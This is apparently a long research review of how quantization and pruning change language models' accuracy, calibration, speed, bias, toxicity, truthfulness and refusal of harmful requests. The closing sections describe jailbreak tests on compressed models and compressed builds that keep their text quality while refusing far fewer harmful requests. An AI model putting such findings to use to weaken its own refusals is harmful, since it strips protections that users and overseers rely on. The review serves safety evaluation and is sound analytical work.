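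Compression harmed smaller models more. On two tasks that require careful reading and complex reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B lost up to half its performance when quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, while Qwen2.5-32B kept its performance. Quantization generally preserved tool use better than pruning, although unstructured pruning with Wanda did nearly as well.

Dong and colleagues also tested compressed models on finding a detail in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. All the models hit a limit at about 32,000 tokens, which the researchers attribute to the models' design and training.

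### Common and rare facts

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found that compression erased more popular facts than rare ones, in relative terms. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it with 11 methods and asked questions from PopQA, which groups facts by the popularity of their subjects.

The uncompressed models answered questions about popular subjects far more accurately than questions about less popular ones, by about 30 points for Llama, and mildly compressed models also did better on popular subjects. But the compressed models kept a smaller share of their correct answers about popular subjects than about less popular ones. With 4-bit AWQ, GPTQ and OmniQuant, the share kept for each group of facts was within 5.3 points of the overall share. With 4:8 and 2:4 pruning, it was 23 to 40 points above the overall share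 for rare facts and 4 to 14 points below it for common facts.

The original models recalled few of the rare facts, so a few correct guesses by a compressed model can raise its retention considerably. The result therefore does not show that rare facts are stored more securely, but it does mean that a compressed model can lose many well-known facts without a large change in its average score.

Even at mild settings, such as 4-bit GPTQ or 30% sparsity with Wanda, Llama no longer correctly answered 22–35% of the questions it had got right before compression. These percentages are not directly comparable with the flip rates that Dutta and colleagues measured, which use a different denominator. The original Llama answered only 26% of the questions correctly, so the losses amount to about 6–9% of all questions. New correct answers offset many of these losses.

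The compressed models often gave their new wrong answers with moderate confidence. Wu and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores on separate questions so that they matched actual accuracy, but median confidence in these wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression. A user relying on confidence scores would therefore not reliably notice what the model had lost.

### Uncertainty

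*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* measures a model's confidence by how many answer options it takes to include the right one about 90% of the time. Its method, conformal prediction, uses 1,000 questions per task to find the score cutoff that achieves this rate, then counts the options above the cutoff on another 1,000 questions. The count is only one or two per question when a model is confident and accurate.

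Each question has six options, but two of them, "I don't know" and "None of the above", are never correct. A model that guesses among the other four needs an average of 3.6 options to reach 90%, so the useful range of the measure is narrow.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of options was 2.45 for the original model, 2.53 with AWQ, 2.35 with GPTQ and 2.94 with Wanda at 50% sparsity. Accuracy and uncertainty did not always change together. On Llama-2-13B, AWQ lowered accuracy only from 60.7% to 59.7%, but increased the average number of options from 2.60 to 2.80.

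In some tests, the damage from pruning increased suddenly. As Wanda removed more of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the number of options on a reading task rose from 1.89 to 2.06 at 40% sparsity, then to 2.53 at 50%. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.0% and then to 59.4%. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 88.0% at 50% sparsity. A sparsity level that works for one model can therefore severely damage another.

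### Larger models and mixture-of-experts models

Von Rad and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger models on GSM8K. At 50% sparsity, Wanda reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 4.8% for Qwen-3-0.6B, from 89.3% to 79.0% for Qwen-3-14B, and from 93.0% to 85.9% for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. AWQ reduced accuracy by 11 points for the smallest model and by less than two points for each of the other two.

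Qwen-3-32B did not fit this pattern. AWQ lowered its score from 71.7% to 55.7% and SparseGPT lowered it to 0.8%, while Wanda slightly improved it. The original model scored well below the smaller Qwen-3-14B, so this test may have had a problem with the prompts or with reading the answers.

Mixture-of-experts models are the main exception to quantization's advantage over pruning. On Qwen-3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, Wanda at 50% sparsity raised WikiText perplexity only from 6.09 to 6.23, while GPTQ raised it to 8.10 and AWQ to 8.70. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that current quantization methods are poorly adapted to such models.

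The accuracy figures for the same model in *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* are hard to trust. The original model averaged 46.5%, far below the 70.4% of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, yet a version with a fifth of its structure removed averaged 74.3%. The SparseGPT results also match those of an unrelated model, DeepSeek-7B, almost exactly on all five tasks, which suggests a mix-up. How well these methods work on mixture-of-experts models therefore remains unclear, which matters because many recent open models use this design.

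### Memory and speed

Von Rad and colleagues measured the throughput and latency of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Throughput is the number of tokens processed per second across many requests, and latency is the time a request takes.

| Build | File size | GPU memory | Throughput, tokens per second | Latency | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 41,498 | 955 ms | none |
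| Wanda, 50% | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 42,337 | 938 ms | 41 seconds |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 71,194 | 588 ms | 41 seconds |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5.40 GB | 10.53 GB | 38,150 | 661 ms | 16.5 minutes |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.40 GB | 10.53 GB | 41,562 | 730 ms | 10 minutes |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 8.50 GB | 20.30 GB | 55,109 | 717 ms | 13.5 minutes |

Unstructured pruning barely changed the model's size or speed because the pruned model was still stored in the dense format, which keeps the zeros. The 2:4 pattern raised throughput by 72% on NVIDIA's circuits for sparse computation, but its files were no smaller, so the software evidently stored the zeros in them too.

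The 4-bit files are 36% as large as the original, not 25%, mainly because the embedding and final layers stay in 16 bits and take up about 2 gigabytes. SmoothQuant's file is much smaller than the original, but the model uses almost the same amount of GPU memory, probably because the software used for the memory test expanded the weights back to 16 bits.

The speed figures depend on the test, which used 1,024 input tokens and only 16 output tokens per request. A GPU processes the input tokens together, so it fetches each weight once and uses it many times. Arithmetic then limits the speed, which favours 2:4 sparsity and SmoothQuant's 8-bit multiplication. AWQ and GPTQ still multiply in 16 bits, so they gain no throughput.

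The model generates output tokens one at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights again for each one. Smaller weights take less time to read, which probably explains why the 4-bit builds had lower latency. Their advantage should grow with longer answers. AWQ and GPTQ both store weights in 4 bits, so the difference in their speed comes from the code that runs them.

Compressing the weights does not shrink the KV cache, which stores intermediate attention results for all previous tokens. This cache can take up a lot of memory in long conversations and reasoning. Liu and colleagues also rounded it to 4 bits, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models lost less than one point on average.

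Distillation produced the fastest models in the comparison, at up to 78,606 tokens per second. However, von Rad and colleagues estimate that it took 120–140 hours on about 256 GPUs. The best distilled LLaMA retained 61% of the original's reasoning score, less than any quantized version did.

### Quantization against pruning at equal memory

In tests by von Rad and colleagues, the 4-bit versions of both main models retained more knowledge and reasoning ability than the pruned versions, and their files were about a third of the size.

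It is fairer to compare 50% sparsity with 8-bit quantization, because the two need similar amounts of memory. Even in an efficient format, a 16-bit matrix with half its weights set to zero needs about 9 bits per weight, including 1 for the positions. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, retained 88% of LLaMA's reasoning score, compared with 40% for unstructured Wanda and 31% for Wanda with the 2:4 pattern. On Qwen, the figures were 97%, 79% and 50%.

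To use as little memory as a 4-bit model, a pruned model would have to lose about 80% of its weights, since 16 × 0.2 + 1 = 4.2 bits. Wu and colleagues found that Wanda and SparseGPT already reduced accuracy to near zero when they removed 70%. There is therefore good evidence that quantization beats pruning at equal memory for models that use all their weights for every token, at least without retraining.

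Better calibration text narrows but does not close the gap between pruning and quantization. Calibrated on reasoning problems, the SparseGPT build of LLaMA scored 55.0% on GSM8K, while the much smaller AWQ build, calibrated on ordinary text, scored 73.3%. Pruning is clearly better only for speed on long inputs, and only with the 2:4 pattern.

The mixture-of-experts result doesn't refute the claim, because the Wanda-pruned build needs about twice as much memory as the 4-bit builds it outperformed. An 8-bit build would be the right comparison, but von Rad and colleagues did not test one on that model.

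A user with a fixed amount of memory can also compress a larger model instead of running a smaller one uncompressed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 3 bits took up about 14.5 gigabytes, as much as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The larger model scored 51.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 35.5% for the smaller one, but it is slower to run. Dong and colleagues also found that large quantized models did better when there was enough memory for an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model. When there was only enough for an uncompressed model of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the small uncompressed models generally did better.

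### Capability scores and reliability scores

Von Rad and colleagues also measured retention in six areas that they group under reliability: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. They ranked 17 combinations of method and model by capability and by each reliability score. The rank correlation between capability and a reliability score is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, but 0.36 for fairness, 0.33 for privacy and −0.04 for safety.

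The last three correlations are not statistically significant, so von Rad and colleagues warn against inferring safety from capability. The warning is sensible, but with only 17 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so moderate links with fairness and privacy remain possible.

The safety score also averages three measures that can move in opposite directions: refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and willingness to answer harmless requests from XSTest. On LLaMA, Wanda with the 2:4 pattern lowered refusal of harmful requests from 87.0% to 59.5%. The other two scores rose, so the average still shows 96% retention.

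The jailbreak results are especially doubtful. The classifier that scored them agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled replies. Many values also recur exactly. For example, three different compressed versions of Qwen scored 35.00% on a set of 1,300 jailbreak prompts, and both original models scored 86.97%. Such coincidences are unlikely and may be due to errors in the data. Since the jailbreak results make up a third of each safety score, the correlation of −0.04 is weak evidence of how compression affects refusal.

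## What happens to bias, toxicity and truthfulness?

Quantization to 8 or 4 bits usually leaves a model's average scores for bias, toxicity and truthfulness close to the original's, although many individual answers change. Pruning half the weights has larger and less predictable effects. It nearly doubled one model's rate of stereotyped answers but left another's unchanged. Some apparent improvements come from models that can no longer write coherent text or that answer fewer questions.

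### Toxic text and biased choices

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Degeneration harm is toxic or demeaning text that a model writes, for example when it continues a hostile passage from the web. Representational harm, as they measure it, is a tendency to rely on stereotypes when choosing between people. They test this with BBQ and UnQover. One UnQover question describes a Christian man visiting a Hindu man and asks which of them had a reputation for being civilized, though the text gives no reason to choose either.

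They compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used LLM.int8(), AWQ, GPTQ and four pruning methods: magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM, which adds gradients to Wanda's score. They pruned at sparsities from 10% to 60% and in the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns, for a total of 140 compressed models across all methods. The original models were released in 2023, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

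Classifiers rated Llama-2-13B's text as more respectful as pruning increased. With heavy magnitude pruning, its toxicity and disrespect scores fell almost to zero because the model no longer wrote English and the classifiers rated its gibberish as harmless. The tests of biased choices avoid this problem because the software picks the answer option with the highest probability. On these tests, bias stayed about the same or rose as pruning increased, except with magnitude pruning, which damaged the model too much for a clear pattern.

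Toxicity can also fall without a fall in bias in models that haven't been compressed. Fine-tuning brought Tülu-2's toxicity close to zero, but its 13-billion-parameter version had a slightly higher bias score than Llama-2 on BBQ's disambiguated questions (8.4 against 7.2).

Pruning can make a model's text look more or less toxic, depending on the method. ToxiGen has 6,016 prompts designed to provoke hate speech, and before pruning, Tülu-2-7B gave toxic replies to 0.10% of them. At 50% sparsity, this fell to 0.05% with Wanda but rose to 0.37% with GBLM, and to 0.75% with GBLM in the 4:8 pattern. Even the highest rate is only about 45 replies.

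Quantized models stayed closest to the originals on both kinds of harm, which also means they kept whatever biases the originals had. Pruned models began to diverge at around 40% sparsity. The difference is probably because rounding changes the weights less than pruning does. If the weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to 4 bits in groups of 128 causes a squared error of about 1% of the sum of their squares, compared with about 7% for setting the smaller half to zero.

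### Trustworthiness scores and refusals

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2, its chat version and Vicuna. They compared 2:4 pruning with AWQ and GPTQ at 8, 4 and 3 bits on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores eight areas from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. No score dropped by as much as 3 points with 8-bit weights. Pruning had much larger effects, as these changes in points show:

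| Model | Pruning method | Stereotypes | Toxicity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Magnitude | +25.7 | −4.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-2 | SparseGPT | +3.7 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda | +39.7 | +3.4 | −4.4 |
| Llama-2-chat | Magnitude | −22.3 | −31.6 | −2.7 |
| Llama-2-chat | SparseGPT | −10.6 | −10.2 | +1.4 |
| Llama-2-chat | Wanda | −5.0 | −31.7 | +6.2 |
| Vicuna | Magnitude | +13.3 | +10.2 | +22.3 |
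| Vicuna | SparseGPT | −29.3 | +9.3 | +22.6 |
| Vicuna | Wanda | −38.0 | +12.4 | +28.1 |

Wanda improved Llama-2's stereotype score by about as much as it worsened Vicuna's. Some of these changes may not reflect real changes in bias. Hong and colleagues count any reply outside the expected answers, such as "agree" or "disagree", as a refusal, so a model that no longer understands the question can appear less biased. Refusals also affect the fairness score, which comes from predicting the incomes of men and women. The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-2-chat scored as fairer than the original only because it refused more than half of the time.

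At 4 bits, no score for Llama-2-chat dropped by more than 5 points, and its score for recognising immoral actions rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and 76.3 with GPTQ. Hong and colleagues suggest that moderate quantization may bring out hidden abilities. The gain is weak evidence that quantization improves ethical judgement, because it disappeared at 3 bits and such gains often occurred where the original model did badly. Changing the calibration sample could also move some of GPTQ's 4-bit scores by more than 5 points.

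With GPTQ at 3 bits, the toxicity score, where lower means more toxic, fell by about 50 points, while MMLU accuracy fell by only about 8. The model replied to 80% of the prompts, compared with 10–60% for the versions with more bits, and did not follow an instruction not to write toxic content. A chat model may therefore write more toxic text when compression stops it from following instructions.

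AWQ performed better than GPTQ at 3 bits, but *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found GPTQ more reliable for small models at 4 bits. AWQ lowered the overall trustworthiness score of Qwen2.5-0.5B by about 4%, while models with more than 1.5 billion parameters lost less than 2%.

### Does Wanda amplify bias most?

Rath and Maliakkal asked three chat models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, before and after pruning. The correct answer was always "unknown". The table shows the share of stereotyped answers at 50% sparsity, averaged over questions about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Random guessing would give about 33%.

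| Model | Original | Random pruning | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 32.8% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 32.4% | 33.6% | 14.4% |

With Wanda, Mistral-7B's stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%, while its perplexity rose by only 3.5%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda generally preserves perplexity best and amplifies bias most. At this sparsity, the claim about bias holds only for Mistral. Wanda left Gemma-2 and Phi-3.5 near their original rates of stereotyped answers, while magnitude pruning more than doubled Phi-3.5's rate. That increase probably reflects guessing, since the new rate is close to 33% and magnitude pruning had badly damaged the model.

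They attribute this to Wanda keeping the weights that are most active on ordinary text and discarding those that help a model recognise ambiguity. This could partly explain what happened to Mistral, but not why the same scoring rule had so little effect on the other two models.

Even Mistral's preference for stereotypes may not have become stronger after pruning. The original model answered "unknown" 60.5% of the time, so about 71% of the answers that named a person were stereotyped. After pruning, that share was at least 51.9%, but it could be above or below 71%, depending on how often the model still answered "unknown". The pruned model was not simply guessing, though, because it gave stereotyped answers to 61.7% of the age questions and 58.5% of those on socioeconomic status.

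At 70% sparsity, Wanda raised the share of stereotyped answers in all three models, to between 33% and 41%. But Gemma-2 chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, about what random guessing would produce.

Rath and Maliakkal also looked at questions to which the unpruned model never gave a stereotyped answer in five attempts. With 70% of their weights removed, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer to 47–59% of these questions. Guessing could explain this result, since it would produce 33% if the five answers always agreed and 87% if they were independent. With 50% of the weights removed, the share was 1.3% for Gemma-2, 7.9% for Phi-3.5 and 41.1% for Mistral.

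They compare the 47–59% with a finding that quantization flips up to 21% of answers, and conclude that pruning is categorically riskier. The comparison is unfair because it sets very heavy pruning against mostly 4-bit quantization and uses two different measures. Their companion study, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), used the same questions and random seeds. According to Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), 3-bit quantization in that study turned 6–21% of previously unbiased items stereotypical. That is a larger share than Wanda turned in Gemma-2 at 50% sparsity and a smaller share than it turned in Mistral.

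The results support the narrower conclusion that a pruned model can have almost the same perplexity as the original and still give many more stereotyped answers, and that a test on one model does not predict what will happen to another.

### Flips in 50 quantized models

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) report the 21% figure in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They made five quantized versions of each of ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One version had 8-bit weights and the others had 4-bit weights, made with round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant. The tests used about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets.

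Average bias scores were compared before and after compression for each dataset and social category, such as age or religion. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the changes were statistically significant, with increases and decreases about equally common. About 2% of the changes were significant for the 8-bit versions, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

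Even where the average did not change significantly, 13–14% of individual answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% flipped on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations.

Flips were concentrated among uncertain answers. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, on a scale where 0 means the model gives one option all the probability and 1 means all options are equally likely. Answers with entropy above 0.66 flipped 10–20% of the time, while answers below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be less certain before quantization, more answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause flips, although the fine-tuning may have changed other things too.

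The BBQ result depends partly on how Hua and colleagues determined the models' answers. They calculated the probability of each option's text, and the models gave almost no probability to "unknown". Entropy clustered around 0.63, the value when probability is split equally between two of the three options. The models were therefore often close to choosing at random between the two people in the question, and a small rounding error could change which one they chose. By contrast, Gemma-2 answered "unknown" 93% of the time in Rath and Maliakkal's test, where it had to write the letter of its answer.

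The 21% for FMT10K is also uncertain because Llama Guard decided which replies were biased. One person checked its labels on other open-ended datasets and found that between 40% and 90% of the flips it had detected were real, depending on the dataset.

### Open-ended answers from newer models

A model can do well on BBQ and still produce stereotypes in open-ended answers. Ferrara tested builds of Qwen3.6-27B that ranged from about 5 bits per weight down to about 1. They answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, but an independent judge model found stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers.

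These results do not establish that quantization increases bias, although Ferrara describes increased bias as its main side effect. With the independent judge, the rate was 23.8% for the 4-bit build and 26.6% for the 1-bit build. With a smaller judge from the Qwen family, it rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. The evidence is stronger from a second set of prompts, which ask the model to continue biased text. On these prompts, the 2-bit build showed more bias than the 4-bit build with both judges, and the independent judge's rate rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits.

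To explain why BBQ answers change less than open-ended ones, Ferrara treats rounding as random noise in the model's preference for one continuation over another. If the original prefers an unbiased continuation by a margin m and the noise has a standard deviation σ, the chance that the preference reverses is

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ. If σ rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of a reversal rises from 16% to 31% for a margin of 0.5, but only from almost zero to 0.1% for a margin of 3. Ferrara suggests that training produces wide margins for multiple-choice answers but not for avoiding stereotypes in free text. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding about uncertain answers, but nobody has measured the margins directly.

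Other studies of generated text found little or no increase in stereotypes. According to Ferrara's summary, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping and reduced toxicity. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found no increase in stereotypes in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, though some of its tests could only have detected large effects. The smallest model's answers became less varied, while the two larger models mainly changed in style and used 12–19% more em dashes.

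### Demographic groups, languages and dialects

An average bias score can stay the same while the scores for particular groups diverge. On BBQ, Xu and colleagues found that LLM.int8() raised Llama-2-13B's bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. With AWQ, the changes were +10.6 and −1.5. The increase for age is surprisingly large for 8-bit rounding, and the similar results from two very different methods suggest that something else in the test setup may have contributed.

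Hua and colleagues found that biased answers about men rose by 1.6% across all their models, while those about short people fell by 1.1%. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were +7% for men and −10.3% for short people. The largest changes they report are +18.6% for men, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and −14.1% for short people, in Qwen2.5-14B, although the paper describes this range as occurring within the same model. Comparing many groups across 50 models will also produce some large changes by chance.

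Neither study found a pattern that would predict which groups a given compressed model will treat worse. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of a question matters, because answers to some questions flipped in up to half of the quantized models, while answers to others hardly ever did.

Whether bias scores vary more in English or in other languages depends on the test. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compared five quantization methods and found that scores on a multilingual version of BBQ varied less in English than in other languages, but scores on CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype test, varied more in English than in French.

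Xu and colleagues also compared dialects. Before compression, Llama-2 had higher perplexity on African American English than on standard English, in both tweets and books. Compression raised perplexity on both dialects without narrowing the gap. With half its weights removed, the model still predicted standard English better than the uncompressed model predicted African American English. The texts also differ in content, so dialect may not account for the whole gap.

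### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Xu and colleagues used two classifiers to check whether each answer was both truthful and informative. Their reproduction of Tülu-2-7B scored 57.7%. Quantization changed the score very little, to 57.8% with LLM.int8(), 56.3% with GPTQ and 55.3% with AWQ. The table shows the scores after pruning to 50% sparsity. For the last column, the researchers pruned Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning it on the Tülu-2 data.

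| Method | Unstructured | 4:8 | Unstructured, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 30.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| SparseGPT | 57.5% | 36.7% | 36.5% |
| Wanda | 41.9% | 48.8% | 35.9% |
| GBLM | 37.9% | 29.7% | 35.9% |

Most of the pruned models did much worse than the original, but the differences among the pruned models are hard to interpret. Magnitude pruning and Wanda scored higher with the 4:8 pattern than without it, although the pattern restricts which weights they can keep. Fine-tuning after pruning gave better results on MMLU and in conversations than pruning the fine-tuned model, but it lowered the truthfulness score for SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM.

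The fine-tuning run may affect truthfulness as much as pruning does. The official Tülu-2-7B scored only 32.3%, 25 points below the reproduction, although both used the same training data and neither was compressed. That gap is almost as large as the biggest loss from pruning. It also undermines the claim by Xu and colleagues that the 8-bit Tülu-2-13B, at 55.6%, is far more truthful than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, which needs about the same memory. The claim holds for the official 7B model, but their own reproduction scored slightly higher than the 8-bit model.

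## Do compressed models still refuse harmful requests?

Most 8-bit builds refuse harmful requests about as often as their originals, and so do many 4-bit ones. Results for 4-bit AWQ conflict, as it greatly reduced refusals in one study but did little harm in another. Light pruning made one chat model harder to jailbreak, but heavy pruning made a LLaMA model refuse far fewer harmful requests in von Rad and colleagues' tests.

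### Light pruning and jailbreaks

For *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five areas, including misinformation, cybercrime and hate speech. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak prompts and sent the resulting 2,250 requests to three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They then used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, without retraining, and repeated the test.

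Llama-2-chat resisted more jailbreaks as sparsity rose to 20%, and its refusal rate increased by an average of 8.5% across the five areas. At 30% sparsity, it did worse than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral-Instruct hardly changed. Llama-2-chat was the safest of the three before pruning and the only one trained with human feedback. Hasan and colleagues therefore conclude that pruning helps only models that already have enough safety training.

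Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama-2-7B's blocks, so pruning those layers to 20% sparsity removes only about 7% of the blocks' weights. Pruning all the linear layers to 20%, or only the layers outside attention, gave less protection than pruning only the attention layers.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that pruning makes the model depend less on its training examples and handle unfamiliar prompts better. They measured how much of the attention from words in the harmful task went to other words in the task rather than to the surrounding jailbreak text. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as resistance did. The pruned model also had higher perplexity on the jailbreak prompts than the original, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to unnatural text. But higher perplexity on unusual text could equally be a sign of damage, and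 only a handful of sparsity levels were tested, so the matching peaks are weak evidence of a cause.

Hasan and colleagues' other tests provide little further evidence. When they put AdvBench requests into the same jailbreak prompts, the original model refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the model with 20% sparsity refused 5,706. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the original model, none at 30% sparsity, and four at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but an exact test gives about 0.09, and comparing four sparsity levels made a false positive more likely.

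### Sixty-six quantized variants

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) made 66 quantized variants of four models and tested them on four safety benchmarks. One benchmark was their own set of 1,067 questions, for which people labelled 4,268 answers. According to Kaya, a judge model that had been checked against human labels scored the variants.

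No method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, bit widths and models. AWQ and QUIK did well at 4 bits, while AQLM and Q-PET did well at 2 bits, so a method's ranking at one bit width does not reliably predict its ranking at another.

Both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training could weaken safety, and techniques that involve training, such as QLoRA, weakened it more. The training text may be one reason, as *Q-resafe* (2025) warns that the datasets used during quantization can introduce safety risks even when they make the model more useful.

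### Good text quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar asked whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, of which six are original or near-original baselines and 45 are compressed builds. The models have 1 to 7 billion parameters. The builds include llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds.

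Kadadekar measured quality by how coherent the replies were and how closely they resembled reference texts. A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell too far. The quality scores below are BERTScores, which use a language model to compare the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text.

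| Model | Format | Change in quality, in points | Change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 |
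| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list. In two more, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and safety collapsed together, which an ordinary quality check would catch. The llama.cpp formats did much better. As scored by the judge model, the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.7 points in any build in Q4_K_M or a larger format. The largest changes were 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K.

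Quantization alone may not explain why Q4_K_M differs from the other 4-bit builds. The number of builds in each format implies that all the baselines belong to the llama.cpp series, whereas the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in two other programs. Differences in how these programs format prompts could change refusal rates. The 8-point gains in quality for Llama-3.2-1B also suggest that something besides rounding changed, since rounding should not bring a model's replies much closer to reference texts.

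The size of the losses also depends on the scoring. With the judge's labels, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, rather than 62 and 68. No Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points on those labels, so the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B would not meet the 10-point threshold. However, Kadadekar reports that all ten builds stayed in their categories after relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4. These scoring differences are too small to explain the losses of 50 points or more, but the smaller losses are less certain.

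Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across each model's builds, using 36 pairs of measures. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is only weak evidence that quality does not predict safety, because about 97% of pairs would be mixed if each of six models had a random sign. The ten individual builds are better evidence, because a quality check would have approved each one.

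### Internal probes and a screen for refusal wording

Kadadekar tried to identify the dangerous builds from measurements inside the model, using the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals:

- The uncertainty of the first token of a reply did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.
- The refusal direction, along which a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every build, where 1 means an identical direction.
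- Changes in how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy were no more informative.
- Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. However, this was equally true of dangerous and harmless builds.

The wording of refusals was more useful, because builds with lower refusal rates tended to vary their openings and write longer refusals. Kadadekar measured the size of the change from the baseline in four such features, rescaled each change to between 0 and 1, weighted it by how strongly the feature correlated with loss of refusal, and combined the results into a score called the Refusal Template Stability Index.

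With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten builds on the list for direct safety testing and classed 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same builds. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, though this did not test the choice of features or cutoff. With only ten dangerous builds, detecting all of them is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The share of distinct openings alone identified nine of the ten.

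The index also saves little work because computing it requires the compressed model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies can count the refusals directly. The index could still be a useful warning when keyword matching and a judge disagree.

Kadadekar acknowledges that the study used no human labels, included no models above the 7-billion-parameter class, and did not test other languages or multi-turn conversations. Its findings apply to small models that people run on their own hardware, and may not hold for larger ones.

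### Quantization and sampling temperature

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models in 16-bit precision, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Six judge models labelled the roughly 322,000 replies, or 2,000 per combination of settings.

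Quantizing to 4 bits with AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safety training. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Raising the temperature mainly made decisions less stable. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate of inconsistent decisions reached 53% in the most affected case, even where the average attack success rate changed little. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

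*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found similar instability but did not compare compressed models. Four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the models refused in some runs and complied in others.

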